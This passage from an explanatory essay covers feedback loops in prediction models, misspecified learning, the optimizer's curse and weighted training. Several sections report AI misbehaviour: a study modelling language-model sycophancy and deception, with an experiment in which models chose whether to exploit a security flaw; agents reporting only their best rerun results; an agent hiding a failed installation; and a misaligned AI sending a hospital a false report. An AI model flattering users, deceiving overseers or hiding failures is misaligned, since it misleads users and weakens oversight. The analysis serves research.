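The table also does not cover the situation in most hospitals, where doctors already treat some patients and not others, and a model uses more than one yes-or-no feature. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work. They recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model did harm, if a hospital deployed it without a proper evaluation.

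### What calibration reveals

A model is calibrated if its percentages are correct. In the cancer example, the AUC rises but calibration fails. The model still predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 30% do.

This might suggest that hospitals should monitor calibration instead, and that a model which stays calibrated is safe. In a sense it is, because van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such a model has changed no outcomes. If the model was calibrated before deployment, its prediction for each group equals the group's old survival rate. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same prediction equals the new rate, so the two rates are equal. For each group,

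change in survival = (change in the share treated) × (effect of the treatment)

and this can be zero only if the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment makes no difference to it. A hospital that introduced a model to improve survival should therefore hope to see calibration fail.

A failure shows that something changed, but not whether the change was for the better. Suppose radiotherapy had been harming the patients with fast-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive without it. The model would again be wrong by 20 points, and its AUC would have fallen to 0.5, the score of a model that guesses, even though average survival would have risen from 60% to 70%. A calibration measure that reports only the size of the error would be the same whether the change harmed patients or helped them. The direction of the error would differ, because survival is below the prediction in the harmful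 case and above it in the beneficial one. But using the direction to judge the change amounts to comparing survival before and after deployment, and other treatments or the general trend in survival may have changed over the same period.

Many researchers recommend updating a model when its accuracy declines, but here that would remove the warning. If the centre retrains the model on recent patients, it will predict 70% for slow-growing tumours and 30% for fast-growing ones. These predictions lead to the same treatment decisions as before, so the new model will be calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70. By both measures it is at least as good as the original was when everyone received treatment, but its predictions now include the extra deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues noted in 2025 that guidance from American and European medical regulators on monitoring such models mostly concerned predictive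 performance.

### Mistakes that leave no record

After the update, the doctors might believe that radiotherapy does nothing for fast-growing tumours. No recent record contradicts this, because no recent patient with such a tumour has had radiotherapy. Withholding the treatment is sensible given that belief, and as long as they withhold it, they will see nothing to change their minds.

Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each action is the best one given the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything the agent observes while taking those actions, but they can be wrong about actions the agent never takes. To discover the mistake, the doctors would have to start treating some of these patients again or check the records from when they treated everyone. Those records show 50% survival, though the doctors might attribute the difference to something else.

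In other cases there may be no useful older records. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule under which doctors offer ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. People with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant might fall below this limit, and their survival could then get worse without this potentially life-saving treatment. Nobody would notice if ECMO later improved enough to help them, because they would not be receiving it.

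*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* discusses Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after his heart stopped. His doctors expect that if he ever wakes, he will have severe brain damage and a very poor quality of life. They and his family decide to withdraw life support, and he dies. This decision can be reasonable, but Hans would have died after it even if the prognosis was wrong, so the doctors can't learn from his death whether they were mistaken. Unlike with selective labels, the records contain an outcome, and it agrees with the prediction.

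### The best fit among wrong models

A self-confirming belief fits everything the agent has seen. But an agent can also settle on a model that its own data contradict if it cannot represent a better one. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) describe where such learning can end. They call a model misspecified if the possibilities the agent considers leave out the truth.

Let σ(x) be how often the agent takes action x, Q(y | x) the true probability of outcome y after that action, and Q_θ(y | x) the probability according to a model with parameters θ. The misfit of the model is

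K(σ, θ) = the sum over all x of σ(x) × (the average of ln[Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)])

where the average is over the outcomes that x really produces. For each action, this average is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. Actions that the agent takes often count for more, and actions it never takes do not count at all. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a way of acting that meets two conditions:

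- the agent's actions are the best available according to what it believes;
- it believes only in models with the smallest misfit, given those actions.

The agent's actions generate the data, the data select the best-fitting model, and that model makes the actions look best. (The full definition also covers several agents, and actions that depend on private signals.)

The misfit determines which model a learner who uses Bayes' rule will come to believe. If two wrong models start at even odds and one has a misfit 0.01 smaller than the other, the odds in its favour after 1,000 observations will typically be about 22,000 to 1. The learner can become almost certain of a false model because every alternative it considers fits the data worse.

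Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who watches each student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches the student perform again. In truth, feedback has no effect. Each performance is an independent draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A bad first performance is therefore usually followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The instructor doesn't allow for this and believes that

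second performance = first performance + effect of the feedback + noise

Suppose the instructor starts by criticising everyone below average and praising everyone above it. The criticised students average −0.80 the first time and 0 the second, so criticism seems to add 0.80. By the same reasoning, praise seems to subtract 0.80. The instructor concludes that criticism works better and begins to criticise some good performances too, even though unfair feedback does some harm to the instructor's reputation.

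Suppose this loss of reputation is twice the size of the performance, so that criticising a performance of 0.5 loses the instructor 1. The instructor's behaviour is then in equilibrium when they criticise every performance below about 0.88, which is 81% of them. At this limit, criticism seems to raise performance by 0.33 and praise seems to lower it by 1.43. The apparent advantage of criticism is 1.76, which equals the reputation lost by criticising a performance of 0.88, so the instructor has no reason to move the limit. The criticism does not improve performance, so the regret is the lost reputation, about 0.26 per student.

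The instructor's data contradict the model, which predicts that among students who get the same feedback, those who do better the first time will also do better the second time. But every version of the model that the instructor considers makes this wrong prediction, so with more experience the instructor only settles on the least bad version. If the instructor allowed the first performance to count for less than its full value, they would learn from the data that it counts for nothing and that feedback has no effect.

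Experimenting would help only temporarily. If the instructor chose praise or criticism by tossing a coin, the two groups of students would start out equally good and both effects would come out as zero. The instructor would then have no reason to be unfair and would go back to criticising weak performances and praising strong ones, so the apparent effect would return.

| Type of equilibrium | Beliefs about what the agent observes | Beliefs about actions it does not take |
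|---|---|---|
| Nash, for an agent with correct beliefs | Correct | Correct |
| Self-confirming | Correct | May be wrong |
| Berk-Nash | May be wrong, but no model the agent considers fits better | May be wrong |

Berk-Nash equilibrium is the most general of these. Esponda and Pouzo prove that when the agent's set of models includes the truth, any Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming equilibrium. If the models that best fit the data also make the same predictions about every action, including those the agent doesn't take, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

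A wrong model can still lead to the right decision. In another of their examples, tax rates rise with income, but a worker believes that every extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate. If the worker estimates this rate from how tax changes with income around their own level, the estimate will be correct at that level and they will work the right amount. A second worker confuses the tax rate on extra income with the average rate on all income, which is lower, and so works too much.

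Esponda and Pouzo also prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they do not prove in general that it will settle. Three years later, *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) noted that the few existing results on whether behaviour settles covered rather specialised cases. According to *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025), most work in this field takes the wrong model as given rather than asking where it comes from.

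### Confusing agreement with approval

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this theory to explain why language models flatter users, make things up and deceive. In their model of sycophancy, a user says something false, and the system can either agree or give an honest correction. The user or a reward model approves of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. The system chooses its answers to win approval, but its own model of approval has only one parameter, θ. In that model, agreement wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so the system can't represent a user who approves of both answers or neither.

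Every time agreement wins approval, or honesty fails to, the system counts this as evidence for agreeing. If it agrees in a share π of cases, the best-fitting value is the share of all its experiences that count this way:

θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

The system agrees when θ is above 0.5 and is honest when θ is below it.

Suppose p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.8, so that honesty earns more approval. A system that always agrees learns that θ = 0.6, which is correct for agreement but implies that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, so the system keeps agreeing. If it is instead honest in a tenth of cases, users approve of 80% of those answers, but θ falls only to 0.56, because the more numerous approvals of agreement still count against honesty. The system would have to be honest more than a quarter of the time before the best-fitting model predicted more approval for honesty. A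 learner that kept separate records for the two actions would need only enough trials of each to estimate its approval rate.

The table shows what happens in four cases, compared with a system that knows both probabilities.

| p_S | p_H | With correct beliefs | With the one-number model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Honest | Honest |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Honest | Honest or sycophantic, depending on past behaviour |
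| 0.3 | 0.4 | Honest | Switches back and forth |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |

With correct beliefs, honesty requires only that p_H is greater than p_S. With the one-number model, honesty is guaranteed only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. If we picked both probabilities at random between 0 and 1, the first condition would hold half the time and the second a quarter of the time.

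In the third case, agreeing and being honest each make the other look better, so neither is an equilibrium on its own. Xu and colleagues describe this case as having no equilibrium, but Esponda and Pouzo prove that one always exists if agents can mix their actions. Here, the equilibrium is to agree a third of the time. Theta is then exactly 0.5, and the two actions look equally good.

In the last row, the system is sycophantic even with correct beliefs because users give more approval to agreement, which is a fault in the feedback. The one-number model adds a separate problem in the second and third rows. Users there give more approval to honesty, but the system fails to learn this and so does not maximise even its own measure.

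This can happen only when feedback could favour both answers or neither, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI used in the GPT-4o update. If a rater instead compares an honest answer directly with a sycophantic one, the honest answer wins whenever the sycophantic one loses, so p_H = 1 − p_S. The one-number model is then exactly right, and the two conditions for honesty are the same.

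Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to made-up facts, replacing agreement with fluency. In their model of deception, the payoff is 100 for deceiving successfully, −100 for getting caught, and 10 for honesty, so deceiving is worthwhile if the risk of getting caught is below 45%. Suppose the true risk is 80%, but the system can't represent a risk above 10%. After many failures it settles on 10%, the closest value it can represent, and expects to gain at least 80 from deceiving. It actually loses 60 on average, a regret of 70 compared with honesty.

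### What the prompting experiments show

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six language models, from small ones such as GPT-5 Nano to the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In the first experiment, a simulated user said something like "I think the earth is flat, right?" and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. It then received a score of 1 or 0, with probabilities that the researchers had set in advance. They instructed the model to maximise its "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at its history of the last ten rounds to see what earned it. They ran each of 100 combinations of p_S and p_H ten times, with 50 rounds per run.

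The results matched the theory's four regions. When only honesty usually won approval, the models were almost always honest by the end, and when only agreement did, they mostly agreed. When both usually won approval, some runs ended in honesty and others in sycophancy. The models switched between the two most often when neither usually won approval. Xu and colleagues conclude that this rules out standard theories in which the agent's model is correct.

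That conclusion is too strong, because the standard theory they compare with describes an agent that already knows both probabilities. A learner that keeps separate records for agreement and honesty, and so could represent the truth, may show the same pattern if it has only ten rounds to learn from. Suppose it starts with no idea how often either action wins approval. After k approvals in n attempts, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

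(k + 1) / (n + 2)

which is 50% for an action that it has not tried. If its last ten answers all agreed with the user and six won approval, its estimate for agreement is 7/12, or 58%. It will go on agreeing, even if honesty would win approval 80% of the time. If only three won approval, its estimate is 33% and it will try honesty. The dividing line is again at one half, but here it comes from a lack of data about the other action. This is closer to a self-confirming equilibrium than to a misspecified model.

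Some histories could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a model has agreed with the user eight times, winning approval six times, and corrected the user twice, winning approval both times. A learner with the one-number model estimates θ = 6/10 and agrees again. A learner with separate records estimates a 70% chance of approval for agreeing and 75% for correcting, so it corrects the user. Xu and colleagues measured how often the models agreed and how often they switched, but neither measure distinguishes the explanations.

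The second experiment gave the models a choice between exploiting a security flaw and reporting it, with payoffs from the model of deception. Xu and colleagues set the models' beliefs through the prompt. They told the overconfident version that its estimate of the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It kept exploiting the flaw almost every time, even when it was certain to get caught. They told the pessimistic version that the risk was above 90% and that safety was its highest priority, and it almost never exploited the flaw, even when there was no risk. A third version had to estimate the risk from its history but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. It exploited the flaw less often as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely once the risk passed 45%.

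The first two results mainly show that the models follow instructions. If an agent ignores its failures because it was told to, that isn't evidence that models ignore failures without being told to. The pessimistic prompt changed the agent's priorities as well as its beliefs, so the beliefs alone may not explain its caution.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers should prevent a system from representing the optimistic beliefs that would justify deception. This works in their model because the pessimistic system is as unable to learn as the overconfident one. Developers would have to know in advance which beliefs are safe, and a system that always overestimates some risk would make worse decisions when the true risk is low.

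All of this behaviour came from prompting finished models, without further training. Xu and colleagues defend the method by citing theoretical work in which a model that learns from examples in its prompt behaves like a Bayesian learner. On that view, the history in the prompt represents the agent's beliefs. The method is a reasonable way to study an assistant that adapts to a user's reactions during a conversation, but it is weak evidence about how sycophancy arises in training. Training changes a model's parameters over a very large number of examples, without a ten-round memory or an instruction to look for whatever earns a high score.

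The theory also assumes that the system uses the results of its usual answer to predict how well a rarer answer would do. Many training methods instead make an answer more probable when it scores above average, so with p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.8, even occasional honest answers should gradually become more common. A neural network uses the same parameters for both kinds of answer, so success with one could still affect the other, but how strongly is an empirical question. Researchers could test this by training a sycophantic model on feedback that approves of both answers but favours honesty, and seeing whether it becomes honest.

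## Two similar distortions with different causes

When a system picks the highest of several noisy estimates, its score can overstate the value of its decision even if everyone involved has the same information. Training that penalises some errors much more than others can also produce worse decisions than it should. Both effects can look like the result of an information gap, but their remedies would not help an evaluator who can't see the system's work.

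### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose a developer compares three versions of a chatbot, all truly worth 0. Each version's estimated value is right on average but has random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer picks the version with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.85, because the chosen version is the one with the most favorable error. With ten versions, it would average about 1.54. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper and published new figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

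The table uses their corrected figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, again with noise of 1. The last column is calculated from how often each option wins.

| Gap between one option and the next | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

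Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, show how the overestimate and the regret are related. In terms of the measure M and the true value V,

M(chosen) − V(chosen) = [M(chosen) − V(best)] + [V(best) − V(chosen)]

The last bracket is the regret. With a gap of 1, the winning estimate is 0.22 above the true value of the best option and the regret is 0.32, so the total overestimate is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave it as 0.22, so its simulation seems to have left out the regret.

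Even with a 27% chance of picking the wrong option, the developer's best bet is the highest estimate if all the estimates are equally noisy and there is no other reason to prefer one option. Gelman (2026) also argues in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is excessive optimism about the result, not bad decisions. This optimism doesn't average out over many choices, because every winning estimate is biased upward. The AI agents that reran almost identical experiments for Epoch and reported the best results benefited from this bias.

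### When one option is less well known

Unequal noise can lead to bad choices. Suppose option A is worth 1 and the developer knows this exactly. Option B is worth 0, but its estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 2. B looks better than A 31% of the time. With ten options like B, at least one looks better than A 97.5% of the time, so the developer almost always rejects the option they know most about and loses 1.

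Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is typical for options of that kind, an adjustment called shrinkage:

adjusted estimate = k × estimate + (1 − k) × typical value

k = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (noise)²]

Suppose options of this kind are typically worth 0, with a spread of 1. A's estimate has no noise, so k is 1 and the estimate stays at 1. For the others, k = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so an option needs an estimate above 5 to beat A. The chance that any of the ten beats A is about 6%.

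When all the estimates are equally noisy, k is the same for every option. Shrinkage then lowers the winner's estimate without changing which option wins.

Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, tested shrinkage on 17 Facebook experiments, each comparing 3 to 72 versions of a message, such as a request to update an email address. They treated the measured results as the truth and simulated new experiments with a fifth as many people. Shrinkage reduced the average squared error by about 15% and did not increase it in any experiment, but it made the estimates of some extreme versions worse. Simple shrinkage does badly when most options are about equal and one really is much better, because it removes part of that option's real advantage as if it were luck.

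A developer can also use half the data to choose an option and the other half to estimate its value. This removes the overestimate, but the choice is based on half as much evidence. Cross-fitting repeats the process with the halves swapped and averages the two results. In simulations with two options, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting corrected the estimate best when the options were equal or fairly close. When one was much better, the uncorrected average was best. They recommend the uncorrected averages for minimising regret, since these use all the data to decide which option is better. Corrections also tend to make an estimate less precise, so a company may no longer be able to tell whether a new version beats the current one.

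The same bias, which is closely related to overfitting, appears when a system chooses from unlimited options instead of a short list. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) gives an example with investment portfolios of 40 assets, chosen using 100 observations. The portfolios looked better than they were when judged on the data used to choose them. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses a portfolio from four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, underestimated their performance because each choice used less data. Estimating the bias with a formula and subtracting it gave a result close to the true performance.

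None of these methods supplies a fact that every rater lacked. Suppose again that two options are worth 5 and 4, and that the raters score the worse one 2 too high. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and option values average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. After shrinkage, the better and worse options average 5 and 5.2 with one rating each, and 5 and 5.96 with a hundred. The worse option leads both times, and by more when there are more ratings. This happens because the amount of shrinkage depends on the scatter of the ratings, and an error that all the raters share doesn't add to the scatter. Splitting the data also fails, because the error is in both halves.

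### Rivals with different information

The winner's curse in auctions has similar mathematics, but there the bidders really do have different information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) distinguishes private values from common values. Dinner with a celebrity at a charity auction has a private value, because its worth to one bidder does not depend on its worth to the others. A mineral deposit may have a common value, meaning it is worth the same to every company that could mine it, although none of them knows how much. Milgrom (2024) describes Robert Wilson's 1977 model of common-value auctions.

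Suppose three companies bid for a deposit worth $10 million. Each has its own geological survey, whose estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of $1 million. The highest of the three estimates averages $10.85 million, so if each company bids its estimate and the winner pays its bid, the winner loses $0.85 million on average. All three estimates are of the same deposit, so the mistake is paying too much rather than choosing the wrong option.

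The rivals' surveys already contain the evidence that would correct the winner's estimate. The average of the three estimates has no upward bias and a standard deviation of only $0.58 million. In the chatbot example, the developer already has all the estimates, so the only way to learn more is to run new tests.

Sensible bidders allow for what others may know by bidding below their own estimates. They become more cautious when they think others are better informed, according to The Conversation's *Making auctions work*. Auctions in which the price starts low and rises can also help, by letting bidders see how long their rivals stay in. Stanford News' *The bid picture* reports Milgrom's finding that these auctions reduce the winner's curse more than auctions in which the price starts high and falls. The winner's curse is therefore like an information gap, because it shrinks when bidders see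 more of what others know.

### Training on unequal costs

Failing to detect pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm is usually an inconvenience. Engineers often build such differences into training by giving some errors a larger penalty. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested whether this produces better predictions, using a case in which missing a disease is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The weighted loss for an image with the correct label y is

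loss = −w(y) × ln p(y)

where p(y) is the probability the model gave to that label. The weight w(y) is 99 times as large for the disease as for any other label.

The alternative is to train with equal weights, which gives neutral probabilities q, and adjust them afterwards:

adjusted p(y) = w(y) × q(y) / (the sum over all labels z of w(z) × q(z))

With only two labels, a neutral probability of 5% for pneumonia becomes 84%. A doctor who took 84% as the patient's actual risk would greatly overestimate it, but anyone who knows the weights can recover the 5%.

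The researchers trained a neural network on 70% of a set of 91,324 chest X-rays, about 64,000 images, giving extra weight to one of four conditions at a time. They also trained an image classifier on two standard image sets, with extra weight on the hardest category in each, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They ran each version five times and judged both methods by the same weighted loss on test images. They also scored the final classifications, giving more credit for correct answers on the weighted category.

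| Category with extra weight | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: neutral training, then adjustment | Classification score: weighted training | Classification score: neutral training, then adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
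| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Neutral training gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in every case, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. In every case except infiltration, the worst of its five runs beat the best weighted run. The final classifications improved less, and for two of the diseases they did not improve.

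An information gap can't explain this result, because both methods used the same images and labels and the engineers knew the costs exactly. Weighted training also did worse on the measure it was meant to optimise, whereas a system whose evaluator sees too little scores well on its own measure but actually performs badly.

### Learning and choosing

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating how a classifier learns to tell images apart from how it chooses an output given what it has learned. The weights give it the right incentive for choosing but can weaken its incentive to learn.

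For example, suppose a partly trained model gives each X-ray in a group a 50% chance of pneumonia, when half really have a 20% chance and half an 80% chance. Learning to distinguish the two halves would lower the average loss by 0.193 with equal weights of 1, but by only 0.008 with weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have the same average but a ratio of 99 to 1. The weighted model already outputs 99% for the whole group, and after learning the difference it would output 96% for one half and 99.7% for the other.

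One could object that weighted training should ignore this difference. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 1%, which includes both halves. Near that threshold, the weights slightly strengthen the incentive to tell patients apart. Learning to separate patients with a 0.2% risk from those with a 1.8% risk lowers the weighted loss by 0.0041 and the neutral loss by 0.0037. So one might expect weighted training to concentrate on the distinctions that matter for treatment.

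The experiments suggest otherwise, perhaps because a network can use the features it learned for recognising obvious cases on doubtful ones too. But Autor and colleagues did not measure which distinctions the networks failed to learn, so their explanation is plausible but not established. They also accept that weighting could give the best incentives where the early stages of learning are very easy.

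Part of the cause may be a shortage of data. Only about 0.3% of the training X-rays, roughly 200 images, showed pneumonia, and with a weight of 99 they make up almost a quarter of the total weight. The results then depend heavily on the peculiarities of a few images. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because it predicts that neutral training would win even without the adjustment, when in fact it loses. This reply isn't decisive, because unadjusted probabilities are fitted to a different target and could score badly on the weighted loss even if the neutral model had learned more.

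Earlier researchers mostly expected the choice of method to matter little. Autor and colleagues cite Elkan's 2001 conjecture that adding costs to the training may not change performance much. Three of them had also found only a small effect in earlier work on pneumonia alone, with two labels, so the disadvantage may grow with the number of categories.

### Learning the probabilities first

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) makes a more general case for training a model to give accurate probabilities and bringing in costs only when someone makes a decision. In this theory, a model learns to tell cases apart until the improvement in its loss no longer justifies the extra resources, such as a larger network. If weights shrink the improvement from further learning, the model stops earlier and its probabilities stay closer to the average.

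Suppose a neutral model would learn to divide patients into two equal groups with risks of 30% and 70%, while a weighted model would learn to divide them only into groups with risks of 45% and 55%. A miss counts as a loss of 2 and a false alarm as a loss of 3, so treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 60%. With the neutral model, doctors treat the second group, and the average loss is 0.75 per patient. With the weighted model, neither group's risk reaches 60%, so doctors treat no one and the average loss is 1. Changing the threshold later cannot make the weighted model separate patients as well as the neutral one. Gans proves that, under the theory's assumptions, neutral training is at least as good as weighted training for every decision that depends on the same yes-or-no outcome. A hospital could therefore change how it weighs misses against false alarms without retraining the neutral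 model.

But the theorem assumes, among other things, that weighting makes extra information less valuable across the whole range of probabilities. Gans shows that this assumption fails for the usual weighted loss if either weight is above 1, as with the 1.98 in the X-ray example. Halving both weights would satisfy the assumption, but it would also make everything the model learns count for less, so the comparison depends on how one scales the loss. The theorem therefore supports neutral training in many cases but doesn't prove that the results of Autor and colleagues hold generally.

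Weighted training is easier to defend when people will not or cannot adjust the probabilities. In the pneumonia experiment, it did better than neutral training with no adjustment. Gans also considers users who must work to interpret detailed probabilities, and cites a study in which radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgments. A less informative model can be better for such users if the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses. But a designer could often save the same attention by keeping the neutral model and showing users a simple recommendation.

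A stable objective also weakens the case for keeping preferences out of training. Gans shows that RLHF improves a model's expected performance if the reward matches what people want and their aims don't change. If users want different things, it can be better to keep a range of possible answers and choose among them later. Neither approach corrects ratings from people who saw too little. A neutral model trained on those ratings would accurately predict the chance that the raters will approve of the work, but this differs from the chance that the work is good.

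### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | More data of the same kind | Shrinkage | Neutral training, then adjustment | Seeing what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's curse | The overestimate shrinks | Corrects the estimate and sometimes the choice | Does not address the cause | Helps only as another measurement |
| Unequal costs in training | The disadvantage should shrink | Does not address the cause | Improves the score on the weighted measure | Not needed, though better images would help either method |
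| Information gap | The error remains | The error remains | The model still learns the mistaken ratings | Scores change, and the ranking may reverse |

The simplest test for the optimizer's curse is to get new ratings of the winner from the same kind of people. Suppose the true values are 5 and 4, and each option gets one rating with a standard deviation of 2. When the worse option wins, its rating averages about 5.5, but new ratings of it will average 4. If the raters instead lack a fact and score that option 2 too high, new ratings will keep averaging 6 unless they come from people who know the fact, whose ratings will average 4.

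The test for unequal costs is to train a second model with equal weights, adjust its probabilities, and compare the two models on the weighted loss. More data and larger models should also narrow the difference, because in Gans's theory the two methods do equally well when learning costs nothing.

A system can have several of these problems at once. Suppose it generates many drafts and picks the one with the highest average rating, a 7. New ratings from similar people average 6, and people who can also check the sources give it a 4. About 1 point of the 3-point overestimate came from picking the highest score, and about 2 came from what the original raters could not see.

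## How the distortion can be detected

Only raters who could check the sources found the last 2 points of the draft's overestimate. Any attempt to find a distortion by analysing the existing records more carefully can likewise miss part of it.

### Two worlds with the same records

The bank's officers approved 20 of 100 applicants with low credit scores, and 18 of those 20 repaid. Of the 80 applicants they refused, perhaps 72 would have repaid (world A), or perhaps only 32 (world B).

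- The check uses only the records. It can be any calculation, such as accuracy on loans that the bank held back from training.
- Both worlds produce the same records. The bank's files are identical in A and B, because nobody could record what the refused applicants would have done.
- The true value of a decision differs between the worlds. Lending to all 100 applicants is worth 60 in A and −100 in B.

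A calculation on identical files gives identical results, so no check of this kind can tell the bank which world it is in. If chance affects the records, the argument needs each possible set of records to have the same probability in A as in B. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time in A will then raise the alarm only 5% of the time in B, where there is something to find. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion:

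odds of B against A after seeing the records = odds before × P(records | B) / P(records | A)

The fraction equals 1, so the records leave the odds where they were, however many there are.

The distortion can be hard to detect even when the records in A and B differ slightly. Suppose one case in 1,000 leaves a trace in B that it would not leave in A. After 100 cases, there is only about a 10% chance that any trace exists, so no test can flag B more than 10 percentage points more often than it flags A. After 3,000 cases, the chance is 95%, and a test for the right kind of trace will probably succeed.

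Inspecting the trained model does not help the bank. Training produces the model from the records and some random numbers, so the bank would get the same model in both worlds. Even if the bank fully understood how the model works, it would not learn who repays. Inspection may help with the agent that hid a failed installation, because the agent has a record of the commands it ran, which the evaluator lacks. Its internal activity may therefore differ even when the logs are the same.

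Each premise suggests a way to detect the distortion or avoid its harm. Most checks bring in data from outside the records. An analyst can also rule out one of the worlds by assumption, for example by limiting how much refused applicants may differ from approved ones. Sometimes the two worlds do produce different records, but the usual score doesn't measure the difference. The instructor who trusted criticism had data that contradicted the whole model, and a loss of calibration after deployment shows that a medical prediction changed something. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the records are uninformative, because analysts may not have made the right calculation. The difference between the worlds is harmless if the same decision is best in both, and a designer can restrict a system to decisions that can't go badly wrong in either.

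### When the predictions match the known totals

An AI can pass the natural check of comparing its predictions with figures that people already trust and still do harm. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example.

A hospital knows that a risky treatment would work for 40 of 100 patients, but not which ones. It gives an AI new information that splits the patients into a group of 40 and a group of 60, and asks how often the treatment works in each. The treatment actually works for everyone in the group of 40 and no one in the group of 60. The hospital treats any group with a reported success rate of at least one half. A successful treatment is worth 1, a failed one −1, and no treatment 0.

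| | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate in the group of 40 | 100% | 0% |
| Reported success rate in the group of 60 | 0% | 67% |
| Total successes implied | 40 | 40 |
| Patients the hospital treats | The group of 40 | The group of 60 |
| Value the hospital expects | 40 | 20 |
| True value | 40 | −60 |

The false report implies 60 × 2/3 = 40 successes, which matches the total the hospital knows. The hospital expects to gain 20 but loses 60, when it could have ignored the AI, treated no one and lost nothing. Fudenberg and Liang consider an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that its objective conflicts with the designer's. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on motive, so an honest error that moved the successes to the wrong group would also match the known total.

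Fudenberg and Liang's 2026 version of *Friend or Foe* proposes two limits. One is a quota, where the hospital fixes how many patients to treat and the AI chooses only which ones. With a quota of 40, the best case is still 40 successes, but the worst is 40 failures instead of 60. With a quota of 20, the best case is 20 successes and the worst is 20 failures. A quota reduces the possible loss, but that loss is still as large as the possible gain.

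Limiting the information the AI receives can also improve this ratio. Suppose the hospital withholds enough information that every group of patients the AI can tell apart has at least a one in three chance of success. Since the average chance is 40%, the AI can then identify at most 10 patients as certain successes (10 × 1 + 90 × 1/3 = 40). With a quota of 10, the hospital gains 10 in the best case, when the AI picks those patients. In the worst case, the AI picks patients with a one in three chance, and the hospital loses 10 × (2/3 − 1/3), or about 3.3. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss.

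The best restriction treats information about successes and failures differently. Where most patients would not benefit, the AI should be allowed to use information that identifies clear successes, but the hospital may need to withhold information that identifies clear failures, because a misaligned AI could use it to choose whom to harm. Where most patients would benefit, the reverse holds. Fudenberg and Liang also show that the hospital should rely on the AI most readily in groups with a success rate near one half. In their example, three age groups have success rates of 44%, 70% and 10%. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it stops relying on the AI for the 10% group first and for the 44% group last.

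The 2025 version limits how many people the AI can affect. If 25% of patients need a treatment, the hospital can give the AI only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. To get the 99% treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of them need it, which would contradict the known total of 25%. So the AI can cause at most 1% of patients to be treated by mistake.

These limits reduce the harm from a wrong answer, but they don't show whether the AI's advice is good. They are also hard to set, because the hospital has to judge how much a piece of information could reveal about success before anyone has studied the connection. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can choose the limits freely, and leave deriving them from real data to future work.

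The model has only one round, so the hospital never learns from its results. In practice, results could soon expose the false report. If the treatment really worked for two thirds of the larger group, the chance of five failures in a row would be only 1 in 243. But nobody in the smaller group would receive the treatment, so the results could not show that it would have worked for them.

### Checking a random sample in full

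Suppose reviewers read an agent's final reports and approve 90% of them. The developer picks 100 cases at random and gives experts the logs, the sources and as much time as they need. The experts find that 70 are correct. The 95% interval for the share of correct work is

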